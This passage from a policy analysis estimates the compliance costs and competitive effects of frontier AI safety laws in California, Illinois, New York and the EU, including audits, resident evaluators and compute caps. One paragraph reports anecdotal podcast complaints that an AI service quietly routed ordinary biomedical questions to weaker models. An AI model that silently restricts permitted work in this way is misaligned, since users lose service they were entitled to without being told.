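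The three economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4 per cent. This figure is less certain than the drop at the threshold because it comes from a model in which the rules work like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on the profits of every firm above it. If complying is closer to a fixed cost, it matters much less to a firm with 5,000 employees, and the national loss is smaller. The loss was also confined to incremental inventions, and the economists found no similar fall in the most original patents.

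Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act exempts American companies from an audit of their financial controls if outside investors hold less than $75 million of their shares, and companies have clustered below that limit. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies below the limit tried to stay there by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and releasing more bad news than other companies.

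A company can keep its public float down without cutting research, for example by having insiders buy shares. Bunching in public float therefore shows that companies dislike the audit, but it is weaker evidence about innovation than bunching in employment. The lower investment is more worrying, although companies below the limit were small and often struggling, and might have invested less anyway.

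*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2021) used bunching at several such limits to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost a typical listed company about 4 per cent of its stock-market value. That is a one-off share of the company's value, so it isn't comparable with a yearly cost as a share of revenue. The estimate may also include things that executives dislike but shareholders want, such as stricter supervision by the board. The paper concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American listed companies.

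Thousands of firms are close to the limits in these studies. Too few AI developers are near 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue for researchers to use the same statistical method, so they would have to look at individual companies' decisions.

### Can regulation prompt innovation?

Porter and van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict but well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that partly or more than fully repay the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory required to cut solvent emissions might find a way to recapture the solvent and save money. Critics usually object that a profit-seeking firm should have found the saving without being forced. Supporters reply that managers overlook opportunities, or hold back because rivals would copy the result.

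There is good evidence for a modest version of the hypothesis, in which a rule increases innovation of the kind it calls for. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) studied the EU's carbon market by comparing firms that were alike except that some had an industrial plant large enough to be covered. The scheme increased low-carbon patenting among covered firms by as much as 10 per cent and didn't reduce their other patenting. In American manufacturing, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that research spending rose after compliance costs did, but the number of patents didn't.

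It is much less certain that firms end up better off. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec and colleagues, 2013) reviewed two decades of research and found mixed results on whether regulation improves business performance. The evidence on safety rules is also mixed. Galasso and colleagues cite one study in which mines became 11 per cent less productive when they increased safety after disasters, and another in which stricter workplace inspections did not significantly affect productivity.

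Rogers' results fit the modest version, but the pressure that prompted safety research came from liability and not from an approval process. The chance that a device type had at least one patent emphasising safety roughly doubled after the FDA stopped requiring clearance, apparently because companies now had more to fear from lawsuits.

AI assessment laws could similarly lead developers to invent better tests and safeguards. This would offset some of the burden, but it is hard to estimate how much from the carbon market, where a firm saves money on every tonne of carbon it avoids emitting. A developer that finds a better way to test for biological risk gets no comparable financial reward under SB 53, and may discover a problem that delays its own model.

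### What the harmful rules have in common

Of the regulatory features studied, approval requirements have the strongest evidence of harm. Device makers produced far more when the FDA made approval easier. Pathogen researchers published more papers in total after 2002, but their papers per dollar fell much further than publications did in the chemistry laboratories. That comparison is loose, because the two studies used different measures and the pathogen rules were also stricter in other ways. Rules can also do harm without requiring approval, as the GDPR did when it unsettled the market for web vendors. AI laws that rely on disclosure avoid the most damaging feature in these studies, but they may still do harm.

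The more firms a rule covers, the more total harm it does if it burdens each of them. The GDPR reached millions of businesses that posed little risk to anyone's privacy, and the pathogen rules at first put the same controls on organisms that varied widely in danger. The state AI laws cover so few companies that they could hardly cause losses on that scale. Breadth is a more serious concern in the EU because its threshold is lower.

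Fixed costs matter most when a firm is small or new to regulation. Survey figures cited by Jiménez Hernández suggest that large organisations spent roughly 40 times as much on GDPR compliance as small and medium-sized ones. But many large organisations are hundreds of times bigger, so their cost per employee or per euro of revenue was probably lower. Exempting firms below a threshold protects the smallest ones, but a firm that crosses the threshold faces a sudden increase in costs. Lighter duties that grow with the firm would make that increase more gradual, as would giving a growing company a year or two to comply.

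Uncertainty about a rule makes firms avoid more than it forbids. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues about withdrawing several small apps because the legal position was unclear. Websites with few European visitors dropped more vendors than those with many, possibly because the GDPR's fines depend on worldwide revenue. The current AI laws look weakest on clarity. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, which keeps the required work low but leaves developers unsure what the attorney general would consider a violation. In Stern's study, approval became much faster after the FDA published what it expected, and California could offer similar guidance without adding duties.

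## Do the requirements favour the largest AI companies or their rivals?

The state laws probably give little advantage to either the largest AI companies or their rivals. SB 53 requires almost nothing of a challenger with less than $500 million in revenue, and companies above that threshold spend so much on computing that the cost of an assessment hardly slows them. The law's burden now falls mainly on the leaders, but a much lower threshold could make it protect them from smaller rivals.

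### Two opposite effects

Compliance costs favour large companies because much of the work doesn't grow with the business. A safety framework takes about as long to write for a company with $200 million in revenue as for one with $20 billion, so the smaller company spends a far larger share of its revenue on it. A size threshold favours challengers instead, because it exempts them while imposing a small cost on the leaders.

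Suppose compliance costs every covered company $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue under three versions of a law.

| Company's revenue | No threshold | Threshold at $100 million | Threshold at $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| $200 million | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

With the threshold at $100 million, the company earning $200 million pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does. With the threshold at $500 million, it pays nothing. The share is always largest for a company that has just crossed the threshold. It equals the cost divided by the threshold, which is 10 per cent at $100 million and 2 per cent at $500 million. Raising the threshold therefore exempts more challengers and reduces the share that the others pay when they outgrow it.

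A compliance cost of 0.05 per cent for the leader hardly helps its rivals, so exempting those below a threshold mostly spares them the burden and gives them little advantage. But if the leader had to hold back each model for a month while exempt rivals released theirs at once, the rivals would gain far more than they could from any difference in compliance spending.

### The charge of regulatory capture

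Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Opponents of the AI laws usually use the term to mean that leading developers support rules that they can afford to follow but their rivals can't.

*What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, by Andreessen Horowitz partner Midha (2024), called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". Midha pointed out that nobody had settled whether a model's training cost includes salaries, data or failed runs, and expected big companies' lawyers and lobbyists to shape the answer. The final bill counted only computing at market prices, which left them less room to do so. Midha also argued that better algorithms would bring many more models over a fixed threshold. Cheaper computing does that, but better algorithms do the opposite because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

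The firm's later version of the argument relies on fixed costs. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote that testing procedures and disclosures may be manageable for companies with hundreds of lawyers but onerous for start-ups, which often lack a general counsel. This is true of many start-ups, but few of them will ever train a model that needs about $140 million of computing. In *Viewpoint* (2025), an op-ed about SB 53, Day worries about innovators in "small labs and garages" but does not mention the size thresholds that exempt them.

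In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

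A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them work with Anthropic. The exemption is the better answer, although a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has the light duties. The point about customers covers only start-ups that buy Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could gain from the failure of a start-up that trains a competing model.

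The argument resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote, in response to an investor's criticism on a podcast, that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. In the debate that followed, Sacks warned that a regulatory agency for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval, like drivers at an American licensing office. None of the four sets of rules creates an approval agency. Such an agency would make the charge of regulatory capture much more convincing, because a rich company with experienced staff can wait for approval more easily than a start-up can.

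Kahn concedes that large companies can probably comply more cheaply, but points out that San Francisco has plenty of rules for restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is too reassuring, because frontier AI has so few developers that losing one would matter, which is not true of a city's restaurants.

### Who supported which bill

If the leading companies saw these laws as protection from competition, they should have welcomed them. Their record is mixed.

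| Bill | Large AI developers in favour | Prominent opponents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic; OpenAI in August 2026, after the bill had become law | Chamber of Progress |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Chamber of Progress |

SB 1047 fits the capture theory poorly. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill in summer 2024, before Anthropic's conditional support, or belonged to a trade group that was. Even after the amendments, Amodei told Newsom that Anthropic was "not certain" the benefits outweighed the costs (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The support for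 SB 315 fits the theory better, since two leading companies backed a law requiring a yearly audit that a newcomer would find harder to afford.

But it is often unclear whose interests a lobbyist represents. Transformer notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned on behalf of small companies while both owned stakes in OpenAI. Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Its letter against SB 315 therefore came from a group whose partners include both large incumbents and a leading start-up investor, though partners don't necessarily agree with every letter.

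Companies may also support a law that costs them money because they expect a worse one otherwise. OpenAI endorsed the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to follow the other states' model. A wish for uniform rules explains this lobbying just as well as a wish to hurt rivals does.

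Large developers have influenced the laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting it and removed some provisions after the negotiations, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Removing a duty reduces the burden on the companies that asked, but it does not raise their rivals' costs. An industry group also spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025 (Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*).

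Knowing why a company supports a law wouldn't show whether the law favours large or small developers. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". An exemption for small developers would still help them if a company supported it only to protect its reputation, and a sincere safety advocate could support a law that ruined them.

### Challengers near a threshold

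There is no documented case of a developer cutting short a training run or splitting itself up to stay below an AI regulatory threshold. Outsiders could easily miss one, because companies often keep their training compute secret.

The incentive to stay small is weak in California. A start-up that passes 10^26 operations takes on only the light duties. A company approaching $500 million in revenue has more duties to avoid, but it would have to turn customers away to stay below that threshold. A company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2025, when its revenue rose ninefold, would go from $400 million to $500 million in about five weeks. Splitting up the business wouldn't help, because SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliates.

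European developers have more reason to limit their training compute, since the full duties start at 10^25 operations whatever a company earns. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) predicted that the EU's threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected. Very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer Mistral. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

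Developers can also stay below a threshold and still have a capable model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using more computing power when a model answers. Companies can have ordinary commercial reasons for using each technique, so its use doesn't show that a company was avoiding the law.

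Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that new techniques and better data cut the cost of developing an equally capable model about threefold each year. If the saving comes entirely from using less compute, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year. A company one year behind the frontier could then match today's models and remain well below California's threshold without trying to avoid it.

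Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that AB 1, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would extend the state's rules to more companies. Its threshold of $100 million a year in frontier research spending is low enough that it could cover smaller challengers. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year, and MiniMax $141 million. Both would exceed the threshold if all that spending counted as frontier research, although each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did in 2024. A challenger could avoid the heaviest duties by keeping its research budget below $100 million, but that would probably harm it more than complying would.

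Mowshowitz argues that AB 1 and SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. The argument is more convincing for SB 27, which would target five companies. Under AB 1, a company far behind the leaders could have the same duties as they do.

### Open-weight developers

Laws with size thresholds leave out nearly all open-source developers, so Perault and Ramaswamy's claim that state proposals would compel every open-source developer to comply, wherever it was based, is wrong for those laws. The few developers that are covered have a harder problem, because they lose control of a model once they publish it.

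A covered developer can do most of what SB 53 requires before releasing an open model, including writing the framework, testing the model and reporting the results. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown switch, so the developer need not control copies that other people have downloaded. After release, it can report only the incidents it hears about, because it can't see how people use those copies. The EU Code expects developers to keep monitoring their models, and some of the methods it suggests, such as watching public forums and software repositories, also work for open models.

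A bad test result is a bigger problem for developers who release open-weight models than for those who keep their models closed, even when both run the same tests. A company that runs its model on its own servers can respond by adding a filter, monitoring users or restricting access. Anyone who downloads a model can remove such safeguards, so an open-weight developer may have to withhold the model or retrain it without the dangerous material.

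The EU's exemptions for open-source models end at the systemic-risk threshold, as the forum post *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation* explains. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists Mistral's second Large model as above that threshold. The developer of such a model can submit evidence that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, but preparing that evidence also costs money. In California, AB 1 would let the state's emergency office order a developer to suspend a model's use, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). An open-weight developer could stop hosting the model but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

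In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. That was slightly more than in October 2025. SB 53 took effect in between, but a small change over a few months is poor evidence that the law affected the gap, especially since many leading open models come from China.

Individual companies have moved both towards and away from open releases. Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba showed signs of publishing less, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions of that generation. Epoch AI attributes such choices to business incentives, government strategies and executives' beliefs. None of these examples links a closed release to an assessment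 law.

### Start-ups that build on other companies' models

Most AI start-ups buy access to a large model or adapt a free one. Illinois's act exempts them along with other downstream users, and applies to perhaps a dozen companies, according to the law firm Akerman.

Developers could pass their compliance costs on to customers, but the price increase would be small. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. If Anthropic recovered the full $90 million assumed cost of the testing programme from its customers, its prices would rise by about 0.14 per cent. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on Anthropic's models would pay roughly $1,400 more.

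Restrictions could harm start-ups in ways other than higher prices. Shortform's *Anthropic's Fable Backlash, Nationalizing AI, Inflation Heats Up, California's Broken Elections* (2026) summarises a podcast whose hosts complained that Anthropic was sending users to weaker models without clear notice. Ordinary biomedical questions had reportedly triggered the switch. A biology start-up that relied on the model could lose customers as a result. However, these complaints are anecdotes from a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. No state law requires this kind of switching, and SB 53 matters here only if a company has promised the safeguard in its own framework.

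Start-ups that heavily modify a model could take on legal duties in Europe. The Commission presumes that a company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original systemic-risk model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold for systemic risk, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost nearly $5 million at the price assumed earlier. When the EU's AI Office issued this guidance, it assumed that no existing modification was large enough to qualify (Pinsent Masons).

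### Foreign rivals

Sacks claimed that regulation would handicap American companies because China would not adopt the same constraints. As written, however, the rules for sales in California and Europe apply equally to American and Chinese companies, although SB 53 would be hard to enforce against a company with no presence in the United States. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market and requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative there.

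A size threshold can still leave out a strong foreign competitor. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the European threshold. R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI very roughly estimates used ten times as much compute. The Commission could designate such a model anyway, but until it did, the more efficient developer would escape duties that applied to its rival.

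Chinese companies face other rules at home. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This is closer to an approval regime than anything in SB 53, though it mainly concerns political and other prohibited content rather than mass casualties. Kahn adds that China's rules on labelling AI-generated material are stricter than America's. A Chinese developer may therefore spend less than an American one on catastrophic-risk assessment and more on getting permission to launch.

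South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a process for handling safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer that already complies with SB 53 would have little reason to avoid the Korean market.

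### The cost of computing

Compute is a much greater obstacle to new competitors than the current rules are. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. On research computing alone, OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024 and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to mid-2025, according to Denain and Wu. The table shows how that gap would change if Z.ai had to pay for compliance out of its research computing budget.

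| Z.ai's yearly compliance cost | Left for research computing | OpenAI's spending as a multiple of Z.ai's |
|---|---|---|
| None | $216 million | 23 |
| $450,300 (high paperwork case) | $215.5 million | 23 |
| $10 million | $206 million | 24 |
| $90 million (full testing programme) | $126 million | 40 |

Paperwork would make no visible difference, and even $10 million a year would barely widen an already enormous gap, but the full testing programme would be a serious handicap. A law requiring a company of Z.ai's size to test on the same scale as the leaders would therefore favour incumbents, as Andreessen Horowitz fears, but SB 53 does not require this.

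The cost of competing is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day in that quarter. At that rate, a year of the assumed testing programme would cost Anthropic less than one day's computing. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that computing, data and talent already make entry difficult, and argue that regulation adds to the difficulty. They are right that costs add up, but they don't estimate how much the assessments add. In a later essay, *The Evidence Gap* (2026), they complain that judges almost never have the data to weigh such costs.

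Followers can partly make up the difference by using their computing more efficiently. Epoch AI doubts that they can invent better methods faster than the leaders, who have more chips for experiments and can pay more for talent. Copying the leaders' discoveries helps, but the leaders can also copy theirs. The most promising method is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers and might need several times less compute. Epoch AI guesses that this would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

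Safety rules can affect competition indirectly because distillation depends on access to the leaders' models. If an unfavourable assessment led a developer to offer its strongest model only to selected customers, as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos, followers would find it harder to train on that model's answers. The developer would lose sales but might keep its lead for longer. Followers would face this difficulty even if a threshold exempted them from every duty.

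## How does the burden grow when rules become stricter or differ between states?

The burden grows slowly at first as rules get stricter, then very quickly. For a developer that spends $9 billion a year on research computing, a published framework, government reports and a yearly audit would probably cost less than 0.1 per cent of that. A cap on research computing could cut it by a third. Differences between states add little burden while the laws are as similar as those in California, New York and Illinois, but a California bill introduced in December 2026 would make them much less similar.

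### From publishing a plan to asking permission

The amounts in the table are rough estimates for a developer of that size.

| Measure | Example | Added yearly cost | Added delay | Added legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | SB 53 | Under $0.5 million | None | Fines for breaking the developer's own framework |
| Reporting to government | SB 53; monthly under SB 27 | About $0.4 million if monthly | None | Fines for late or misleading reports |
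| Yearly outside audit | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | About $4.5 million | None | A published list of failings |
| Evaluators inside the company | AB 1 | About $13 million | Depends on their powers | Officials learn of problems sooner |
| Waiting periods and compute limits | SB 27 | Up to billions in lost research computing | Set by law, for internal research | Daily fines |
| Approval before release | None of the current laws | Depends on the length of the review | Weeks or months | Releasing without permission becomes an offence |

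Even frequent reports are cheap to write. SB 27 would require the biggest developers to report every month how they divide their computing between research, reducing risk and serving customers, according to Newsweek. If each report took 83 hours, as in the Commerce Department's estimate, a year's reports would take about 1,000 hours and cost $395,000 at the high hourly rate used earlier. The commercial cost could be larger, because rivals would learn how a company divides its computing.

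### Yearly audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give their auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of their published documents. The auditor must identify any material departures from the law and recommend improvements, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company that newly qualifies has 90 days to hire an auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because coverage depends on the previous calendar year's revenue, a growing company would typically qualify on 1 January and need an auditor by around 1 April.

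Such an audit has no established price. If ten auditors each worked 500 hours at $500 an hour, and the developer's staff spent another 5,000 hours helping them at $395 an hour, the audit would cost about $4.5 million. That is close to the average of $4.36 million that companies reported for their first year under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An audit costing $4.5 million would equal 0.05 per cent of $9 billion in research computing, but 0.9 per cent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million.

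NetChoice called the audit requirement impossible to meet, arguing in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that frontier audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. Schweikert reports that TechNet's representative objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". A Republican senator complained that an early version of the bill would have allowed his next-door neighbour to be an auditor. Legislators then clarified who may conduct audits and what they should include.

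The lack of standards is a problem, but it doesn't make audits impossible. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework. Cooley (2026) sees a parallel in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms. That requirement was also new, and auditors completed the first audits in 2024.

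California has also started to prepare for AI audits. According to the California State Assembly, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly audits but delayed them so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. The final act dropped the audit requirement. In September 2026 the state enacted SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification bodies (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Illinois auditors could use both laws as models before 2028.

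NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* makes a weaker argument, predicting that the audits would drive investment and talent out of the state. Leaving Illinois would not help a developer much because, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the act applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use.

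The legal risk from an audit may matter more than its price. The developer has to send a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general, who can seek fines for the failings it describes. A company can reduce that risk by improving its conduct or by making fewer precise promises in its framework. If many companies do the latter, audits will raise costs without improving safety much.

### Evaluators inside the company

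California's AB 1 would go further by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues that much of what the public knows about the year's loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. She says it is unclear whether any of them met SB 53's reporting threshold.

Suppose a developer has to pay six evaluators $500,000 each a year, plus ten employees at $1 million each to arrange access and answer the evaluators' questions. The total is $13 million a year, or 0.14 per cent of $9 billion. For a company just above AB 1's proposed threshold of $100 million in yearly research spending, it would be 13 per cent of that spending. Two evaluators and three employees would still take 4 per cent, close to the level at which a developer would have to start cutting other work. The added cost would be lower for Anthropic,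 which apparently plans to accept evaluators in its offices anyway.

The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, who watch daily operations without approving each one. Evaluators at an AI company would cause little delay if they worked the same way, but requiring their sign-off before a model could proceed would create an approval regime.

AB 1's effect on timing depends more on another provision, which would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Any delay would add up over successive generations of models, though a developer could avoid most of it by testing during training or by letting its staff use the previous model in the meantime.

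The bill would also shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger. A company would need someone with the authority to report an incident on call at all times, and keeping a post permanently staffed takes about five people. Start-ups may not have the night security staff that large companies already employ.

Bauer-Kahan's summary links the evaluators only to large developers but says the duty to assess applies to developers generally. If the final text keeps that distinction, a company that trains a single model above 10^25 operations, at a cost of roughly $14 million, would have to assess that model even if the company spent far less than $100 million a year on research. SB 53 imposes no such duty on smaller companies.

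### Waiting periods and limits on research

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on the same day as AB 1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who want AI development to slow down and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, wrote the fullest public analysis, *Analyzing SB 27*. From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit the share of computing that a very large developer may use for frontier research, including training runs. It would also make the developer wait before using a new model to automate that research. During the wait, the developer could still sell the model to customers, test it and use it for safety work.

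These rules would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. The figure of five laboratories in early press coverage is probably an estimate of how many companies meet both conditions.

The bill leaves both the cap and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet calculate the burden. Suppose a developer uses 60 per cent of its computing for research and its total computing triples every year. If a cap cuts the research share to 40 per cent, the developer immediately loses a third of its research computing. Its research computing returns to the old level once total computing has grown by half, which takes about 4.4 months.

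| Cap on research share | Immediate fall in research computing | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2 months |
| 40% | 33% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 58% | 9.6 months |
| 20% | 67% | 12 months |

Cutting $9 billion of research computing by a third would remove $3 billion of it a year, 33 times the assumed cost of a full testing programme. The developer could recover some of that money by using the chips to serve customers, but it would lose the research, and a constant cap would keep it several months behind where it would otherwise be.

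Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that SB 27 could gain about a year. By this arithmetic, the cap alone would have to be about 20 per cent to gain that much time, although the waiting period would add to the effect. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so keeping researchers from using the newest models could slow their work considerably.

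The cap would also put laboratories with no customers at a disadvantage. They use nearly all their computing for research, so under a 40 per cent cap they would have to find another use for more than half their chips. A company with a large cloud or subscription business could comply much more easily. The waiting period would instead favour start-ups, because they could use the newest models for research immediately.

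Lifland and colleagues worry that this difference would create a loophole, since a large developer might outsource research to a start-up and get the results back. They also think a large developer could avoid both limits by doing research with models trained on less than 10^25 operations, because new small models may already beat slightly older large ones. That second worry depends on very fast progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, so developers would need about two years to match it with a tenth of the computing, though distillation could shorten that. Both loopholes would lower the law's cost to developers and make it less effective at slowing them.

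Supporters want SB 27 to slow AI development. "That's the point", writes Mowshowitz, who says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have worried about clumsy or overly aggressive implementation. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) also describes the bill as a way to slow AI advances. A legislature can often make a reporting requirement less burdensome without weakening it, for instance by accepting one report for several purposes, but it cannot ease a limit on the pace of development without weakening that limit.

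Both bills are at the start of the legislative process. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that California's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. The bills have strong backing, since Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1. But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. SB 27's April date looks ambitious because an earlier start requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses.

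### The power to stop a release

Newsom's administration laid some of the groundwork for the bills in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes its recommendations, which include state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. AB 1 would let the state's emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz reports that SB 11, another of the December bills, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a proposal for a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself.

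An emergency power places little burden on a developer if officials never use it, but an approval requirement delays every model, including safe ones. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, a model released after a 90-day review would handle tasks about 44 per cent shorter than those handled by the model its developer could otherwise have released that day. Experience with nuclear power and medical devices suggests that uncertainty about what the regulator wants can make such reviews much longer.

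### Why cheap disclosure is weak evidence about stricter rules

SB 53 lets developers choose their tests, their schedule and how to use their computers. Its low cost is therefore almost no guide to the cost of a rule that takes those choices away. Developers may well be able to afford a stronger rule that requires audits easily, though, because an audit mostly adds professional time.

Company behaviour provides equally limited evidence. Developers published frameworks before any law required them, which suggests that they found them tolerable. But no leading developer has voluntarily kept to a fixed limit on research computing for long enough to show how burdensome such a limit is.

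Stricter rules also depend more on good design. A badly drafted disclosure rule produces useless documents, while a badly drafted standard can stop useful work or require the wrong safeguard. Dean Ball made this argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Safety standards for frontier models seemed important to him, but he opposed them for now because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. This concern applies to SB 27, where a difference of a few percentage points in the cap could mean months of research.

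Opponents cannot assume that their predictions about SB 53 apply to the new bills either. Even if SB 53 proved much cheaper than they feared, AB 1 could still be expensive.

### How much work carries over between states

Opponents also argue that many different state laws cost more than any one of them. For frontier models, most of the work carries over.

| Duty | What a developer can reuse | What differs |
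|---|---|---|
| Working out whether it is covered | The same compute and revenue thresholds | States could count compute differently |
| Framework | One document that meets the most detailed law | Small differences in required content |
| Release report | One report | Illinois wants risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Internal-use summaries | The same summary every three months | Different agencies receive it |
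| Incident reports | The same facts and procedures | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere |
| Registration | The same company details | Filings and fees in New York and Illinois only |
| Whistleblower protection | One channel for California and Illinois | New York's act has no such rules |
| Audit | Nothing, as no other state requires one | Illinois only |

A developer can usually comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. An incident report sent to every state within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict only if one state banned what another required, and these three contain no obvious example.

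Lawyers sometimes report differences between state laws that don't exist. Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois's whistleblower rules, which include an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, go beyond California's. Wilson Sonsini says they closely track California's, and it is right, since that state's SB 53 already requires all three measures from large developers.

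Companies can reuse some paperwork across states, but each state's law adds legal exposure. One misleading statement about catastrophic risk could violate all three laws, with a maximum fine of $1 million under each. The three attorneys general could also disagree about when a change to a model is big enough to require a new report.

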